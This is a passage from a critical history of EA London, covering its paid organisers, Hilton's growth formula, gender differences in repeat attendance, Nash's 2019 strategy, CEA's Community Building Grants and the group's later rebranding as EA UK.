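The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that supported the parliamentary group, traced the group's origins to a research project by three members of a Cambridge student society. Its announcement, CSER (2017), does not mention EA London. Hilton (2021), in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, credits two Cambridge students, Stokes and Natalie Jones, with founding the group. EA London's contacts may have made the work easier, but there is little reason to think the group's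 existence depended on them.

The animal welfare group is the only one of the seven with its own detailed assessment. Harris (2019), in *A case study for animal-focused local EA movement building*, surveyed 28 of its more engaged members after running it for two years. Respondents described how their careers, donations and views had changed, and estimated how much of each change was due to the group. Harris reduced the results by 15% for what EA London would have achieved anyway, 20% for answers meant to please the organisers and 5% for answers meant to make respondents look good.

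That left about 1.5 significant career plan changes, for roughly £10,000 of mostly unpaid time. Harris put the cost at £6,410 per change, compared with £470 at 80,000 Hours in 2016. The group may have done a lot of other good, but Harris doubted that including it would more than triple the group's value. The 20% discount was also a guess, with a plausible range of 10% to 70%. The upper end of that range seems at least as reasonable as 20%, since people had told EA London about drastic changes but then gave no evidence of them.

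### A formula for growth

In October 2017 Hilton published a second write-up, with general advice drawn from nearly seven years of community building. At its centre was a formula for the value of bringing a new group of people into the movement:

Impact of growth = Access × (Propensity × Offer) × (Impact potential × Offer)

Access is how easily the organiser can reach the group. Propensity is roughly the share of its members who are altruistic, care about effectiveness and are flexible enough to change their plans. The offer is the help that effective altruism can give them in doing good. Impact potential is what they could contribute, such as money, time or influence. The offer appears twice in the formula because it affects both how many people take an interest and how much more good each of them does. If the formula is taken literally, making the offer twice as useful would make the outreach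 four times as valuable.

Hilton's experience with civil servants shows why the offer mattered. An official in charge of £13 billion of overseas aid told Hilton that effective altruism was interesting, but could not see how to apply it at work. Hilton had nothing useful to suggest. Working with civil servants became easier after EA London and 80,000 Hours researched how they could do the most good with their careers. The research gave people a reason to come and something to do afterwards, and some changed their career plans.

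An attempt to promote effective giving at a large finance company failed. It took a lot of effort and hardly anyone was interested, although one wealthy senior employee took the GWWC pledge. Hilton suspected that most people there judged themselves by what they earned and had little wish to do good. In terms of the formula, the offer and the impact potential were high but the propensity was low. Hilton planned to try less prestigious trading firms next.

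Almost any case would fit the formula, as both of these do, because Hilton had no way to measure propensity before approaching a company and could attribute any failure to low propensity. The post gave no numbers for the terms and no support for multiplying them rather than, say, adding them. Hilton had warned readers to be very sceptical of the advice, and in September 2018 added a note saying the model no longer seemed particularly useful compared with any other. Hilton still stood by most of the practical advice.

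### Whether other cities should pay an organiser

Hilton called the assessment's conclusions "rather weak" and was most confident about outreach to specific groups, such as civil servants, start-up founders and professional poker players. The year's figures do little to support that preference. Hilton had no measured results for HIPE, the finance company had shown almost no interest, and Harris's later estimate for the animal welfare group was worse than anything in Hilton's accounts.

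Hilton thought there was a reasonable case for funding London for another year, because one year was too short a trial for a new organisation and a changed plan might do better. The organisers then sought money for 2018, with more emphasis on people who were already involved. Hilton had "no strong recommendation either way" on paying full-time organisers in other cities.

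## Part-time staff, a new strategy and a CEA grant, 2017–2019

By October 2017, Nash had in effect been running EA London for five months while Hilton looked for a way back into the civil service. Hilton became a trustee of the charity, and the rest of the first year's money covered Nash's pay for three days a week until January. The organisers had to go back to donors for any funding beyond January.

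### The plan for 2018

Morgan, Hilton and Nash asked for £32,945, including £29,066 for pay, by 8 December. In its plan for 2018, Effective Altruism London proposed two part-time posts totalling 1.4 person-years. Nash, as Community Director, would work three days a week at a full-time rate of £21,500, and a Strategy Director would work four days a week at a rate of £21,000. Morgan had developed much of the strategy and was the likely Strategy Director, but because she had been a trustee, the charity advertised the post openly and warned donors that someone better might get it.

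The new staff would focus on Londoners who already knew about effective altruism and wanted help to start high-impact careers or groups. They would run fewer stalls, give fewer introductory talks and ask people less often whether they had changed their behaviour. Hilton still forecast 13 GWWC pledges for 2018, one more than in the first paid year. The extra staff time might explain the increase, but the plan moved effort away from the activities most likely to produce pledges.

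Nash's main target was 390 repeat attendances, meaning total attendances minus the number of different people who came. The idea was that someone who returned had probably benefited from the last event. The count included only "focused" events (such as a meeting for software developers or a session on personal productivity), one-to-one meetings, and other people's events that EA London had sent someone to. The Strategy Director had no numerical target and would use judgement to identify the most promising people and projects.

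A few frequent attendees can add a lot to a total of repeat attendances like this one. Between June 2016 and March 2018, 15 people each came to 20 or more EA London events of all kinds, accounting for at least 285 repeat attendances. Someone who came once and then took the pledge would add nothing to it.

The organisers again listed the best reasons not to give, this time without answering them. The most serious was that volunteers might achieve most of the benefit in a few hours a week. Organisers tend to do the most useful things first, such as running a monthly social that keeps donors motivated, so a thirtieth hour of work each week may add little.

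EA London's history gives this some support. The group drew about 600 people in 2015, when Hilton worked on it for a few hours a week, and 900 in the first full-time year. The comparison favours the volunteers, because up to 440 of the 600 may have come to the two Singer talks. But the only other evidence was Hilton's guess that volunteers would have achieved a third of the paid year's results.

Other reasons concerned the plan itself. Young professionals might do more good by focusing on their jobs than by taking up the side projects EA London wanted to encourage. Staff might learn more from pursuing one measure than from combining several with their own judgement. The movement was about 70% male and mostly under 35, so it might need to hear from people unlike its current members more than it needed help acting on its existing ideas.

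With less than £15,000, the organisers would have employed only Nash, for two days a week. This would have been a fair test of whether a small amount of paid time was enough, but it never happened. Someone later replied under the appeal that EA London was "fully funded for the rest of 2018", but did not say who had paid.

### Who came back

Because repeat attendance was the main target, it mattered who was returning. In August 2018 Nash and a regular attendee published an analysis of attendance records from 5 June 2016 to 8 March 2018. Nash used software to guess each person's gender from their name, then corrected some of the guesses by hand. They acknowledged that this would misclassify some people, particularly those who came only once or twice, and that not everyone fits one of two categories.

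They concluded that women were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to return. They based the first claim on the 481 women and 473 men who had come exactly once, but those figures don't measure first attendance because they leave out everyone who came back, most of whom were men. Women made up 47% of the 1,282 people who came to at least one event, so EA London attracted slightly fewer women than men.

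The larger gap between women and men came after the first event, when 20% of the women and 31% of the men returned for a second. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 12 of the 56 people who came to seven or more events were women.

| Women's share of attendances | Socials | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 June 2016 | 40% | 56% |
| 2017 | 33% | 45% |
| To 8 March 2018 | 34% | 49% |

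The table counts attendances, so a man who went to a dozen pub socials appears in it a dozen times, and the analysis mentioned a group of committed men who went regularly. Women's low share at socials may therefore be partly a result of their returning less often, and it isn't enough to conclude that the socials put women off. Comparing women whose first event was a social with women whose first event was a talk would have been more informative.

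The records also don't quite add up. They show 1,238 attendances by women. Subtracting the attendances of women who came fewer than 20 times leaves about 365 for the four most frequent, or more than 90 events each in 21 months. EA London held only about 70 events a year, so at least one of the tables probably contains an error. If the counts for individuals missed some women's return visits, the real gap is smaller.

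The same attendee then ran two focus groups in the summer of 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. She chose the most frequent attendees of each gender, leaving out paid staff, and asked both groups the same questions. Both groups valued the learning, the career help and the company of people with similar values. Both mentioned the time involved as a drawback, the women more strongly. People in both had felt ill-informed at events, and several had tired of socials because conversations with newcomers kept returning to the same introductory ideas.

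The women had occasionally experienced sexual harassment at events and disliked the anti-feminist views they heard there, but said neither was a major factor in whether they came. But everyone in the discussions had kept coming back, so they could not say why other women had stopped. The organiser recognised this and suggested interviewing women who had come at least three times and then stopped.

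Nobody seems to have done so before people in the movement began arguing about the cause online in 2019. One side blamed alienating discussions. The other replied that there would have to be exceptionally many of them for this to be the cause, and that members generally rated the movement as welcoming. Someone on the first side pointed out that women gave lower ratings than men, and quoted feedback from EA London's impact report for 2018.

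The feedback came from a holiday that EA London organised for 26 guests from 31 August to 3 September 2018. Seventeen filled in a form, and four of them raised gender when asked whether anything had made them uncomfortable. One reported a somewhat sexist comment. The others mostly described a very male atmosphere, and one of them said that some women and queer men felt talked over or ignored.

These are good reasons to run a holiday differently, but they are weak evidence about the attendance gap, because the holiday took place almost six months after the attendance data ended and sharing a house for four days is very different from an evening in a pub. Another participant suggested that whatever draws fewer women to the movement also stops them returning. This doesn't fit well with the attendance data, since nearly equal numbers of men and women came to a first event.

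### From attendance to connections

Nash had other reasons to doubt that attendance was worth pursuing. Hilton had reported the growth of the monthly social as one of the paid year's results, but some socials in 2017 drew more than 70 people, many of them newcomers with little interest in altruism or effectiveness. In its strategy for 2019, Effective Altruism London wrote that this made it harder for long-standing members and keen newcomers to meet people they wanted to talk to.

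The people with the most to offer were also often too busy to come to events. DavidNash (2019) wrote in *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt* that an event competes with family, friends, hobbies and Netflix. Someone who would never spend an evening in a pub might still read a newsletter or talk to a younger person in the same field.

Nash also took the group off Meetup.com. Hilton had recommended the site in 2015 because strangers could find the group there, but Nash objected that people mostly joined Meetup to find hobbies or friends, and that it often gave them a poor first impression of effective altruism. On Facebook, Nash could question people as they joined and message them afterwards. When a reader asked whether Meetup was harmful or just less useful, Nash replied that its default use seemed to have "negative value", though a closed group with entry questions might work.

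Nash's account is plausible, but it is based on impressions. In the 2016–17 figures, newcomers at socials were more likely to return than newcomers at talks or workshops. This does not contradict Nash, because the figures don't measure whether the people who returned were interested in effective altruism or made useful connections. But the group could have used its attendance records to check whether newcomers returned less often after the most crowded socials.

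EA London's aim for 2019 was to "coordinate and support people in London interested in effective altruism". This meant introducing people to each other, and to ideas and jobs they might otherwise miss. Two people considering leaving teaching may never go to the same social, but an organiser who knows both can put them in touch. Nash would do this through one-to-one career conversations, a monthly newsletter, a directory of members, and small events for people in the same career or cause. EA London would also continue the monthly socials and help sub-groups organise themselves.

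The strategy dropped many of the aims that donors had paid Hilton to pursue. EA London would no longer try to raise awareness, increase attendance or press people to give more. It would also stop fundraising for other charities, teaching skills and approaching wealthy or influential people. Nash thought other organisations did some of these things better. It was also hard to predict who would change, and pressing people could make them resist.

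Introductions are harder to count than attendances, so EA London planned to rely heavily on case studies. The examples from 2018 included people who gave more, changed the causes they supported or heard about jobs through the network. These stories could be as unreliable as the answers to Hilton's surveys. Nash would also never hear about some benefits. An organiser in Estonia mentioned in a comment on Nash's lessons that London's newsletter supplied useful material for the Estonian one every month.

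In an overview first published in 2019 and later revised, Nash guessed that 100 to 200 people went to events about once a month, usually within a sub-group, and that fewer than one in ten Londoners who had heard of effective altruism were involved with EA London at all. If that was even roughly right, a group that judged itself by attendance was ignoring most of the people it might help.

Commenters mostly liked the strategy but questioned parts of it. Two disliked its stated vision of "an optimal world". One thought the phrase suggested a specific utopia, and the other thought the vision was far too large for a London group. The first also objected to the focus on people open to changing their cause or career, since someone settled in useful work could still give others valuable advice. Nash agreed with these points.

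The same commenter worried that EA London's measures would reward only the usual effective altruist activities and would miss, for instance, members in government helping each other into more senior posts. Nash accepted this too. Another commenter thought that dropping skills workshops was a mistake, because ambitious people want to improve and would come to events that helped them. Nash replied that specialists taught skills better, and that the main benefit of a workshop was usually meeting people. That is a reason for EA London not to teach the skills itself, but it does not show that people would come to meet each other without a workshop.

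When someone asked whether the plan was just to do more of what already worked, Nash said it mostly was. EA London would test new ideas through small trials and did not intend to hire anyone else. It would help new organisations in London to start and let them grow independently.

### The grant from CEA

CEA's outreach team declined to pay for a London organiser in 2016, but in 2018 CEA launched Community Building Grants, a programme for this kind of work. In *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants*, Harri Besceli of CEA, posting as hbesceli (2018), offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000, mainly to groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid organisers. The default grant for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses.

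Besceli explained that CEA had considered similar plans before but held back because the movement was small, good organisers might have done more good in other jobs, and funding the first group in a city could prevent a better one from forming later. By 2018 the movement was larger and had more money, and CEA thought more highly of what some groups achieved.

Until then, groups that wanted paid staff had depended on appeals like London's, which could fail. An organiser from EA Netherlands said two people there had gone part-time because they could not raise enough money to live on. When a reader asked how a local organiser compared with another employee at a central organisation, the only figure anyone offered was EA London's own estimate from its first year with paid staff.

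CEA wanted to judge groups by how deeply their core members were involved rather than by size or attendance. Nash's direction was close to this, and EA London described its vision for 2019 as similar to CEA's. The prospect of a grant may have influenced the strategy, but it cannot fully explain it, because four months before there was a grant to apply for, EA London's 2017 plan had already quoted CEA on helping interested people become more engaged.

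By October 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) had made 22 grant offers worth $623,000. It would judge the first year mainly by how many group members applied for internships or graduate programmes in its priority areas and reached at least an interview. This measure fitted poorly with Nash's reluctance to push people. CEA recognised that organisers might steer members towards unsuitable jobs to improve their figures, so it also let organisers submit other kinds of results.

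EA London's grant most likely began in late 2018 and covered most of 2019. Nash later wrote that it had paid for full-time work in 2019, but in August of that year Nash told a commenter that the full-time work had by then lasted nine months, which puts its start in about November 2018. Most of the first grants began in October 2018, and applications for the next round didn't close until February 2019. Morgan had left to study independently, so EA London now had one full-time post instead of two part-time ones.

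The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) listed the groups whose funding CEA had renewed by October 2019, and EA London was not among them. This does not mean that CEA had turned it down, since a one-year grant that began in November 2018 would still have had a month left.

*CEA's 2019 Annual Review* reported that the programme made 30 grants that year, totalling $874,962. In late 2019 an anonymous critic, who hinted at having been refused funding, examined this programme and two other sources of money for community building. The critic found that just over half the money from all three had gone to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% had gone to European work. The critic blamed overlapping networks of grantmakers and limited publicity, and did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

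The programme that paid Nash was less concentrated on those three cities than the other two programmes were. Groups in those cities received 24% of the staff time it funded, although European groups as a whole received almost 90%. CEA's managing director replied that it had accepted 80% of applications from the UK and 80% of those from the United States outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The imbalance came largely from who applied. The critic answered that CEA should find out why so few groups elsewhere applied.

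Personal contact may still have helped. CEA accepted 70% of applicants who had already spoken to the head of the programme and 50% of those who had not, perhaps because the conversations helped people write better applications. EA London had such contact. In its 2017 appeal, it thanked Besceli, who went on to run the programme, for advice on its plans, and CEA's *Update on CEA’s group support and EA Community Building Grants* mentions a newsletter for group organisers that CEA produced with Nash. CEA's managing director said that EA London had stood out for the number of its members who took priority jobs. That would be a good reason to fund it, but CEA did not give the number.

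### After 2019

EA London became EA UK in 2022, partly to help people outside London, Oxford and Cambridge, which were the only places in the country with paid organisers. It was still a one-person organisation in June 2025. That month, abrahamrowe (2025) advertised for a new director in *EA UK is hiring a new Director!* and promised at least nine months of secured funding. Effective Altruism UK's *Announcing the new Director of EA UK* named Gergő, who had led EA Hungary. The charity's accounts for the year to March 2025, filed with the Charity Commission in January 2026, show income of £136,490 and spending of £77,080. The annual report for that year (Effective Altruism UK, 2025) lists Hilton as a trustee, but Hilton is not among the four trustees on the Commission's register.
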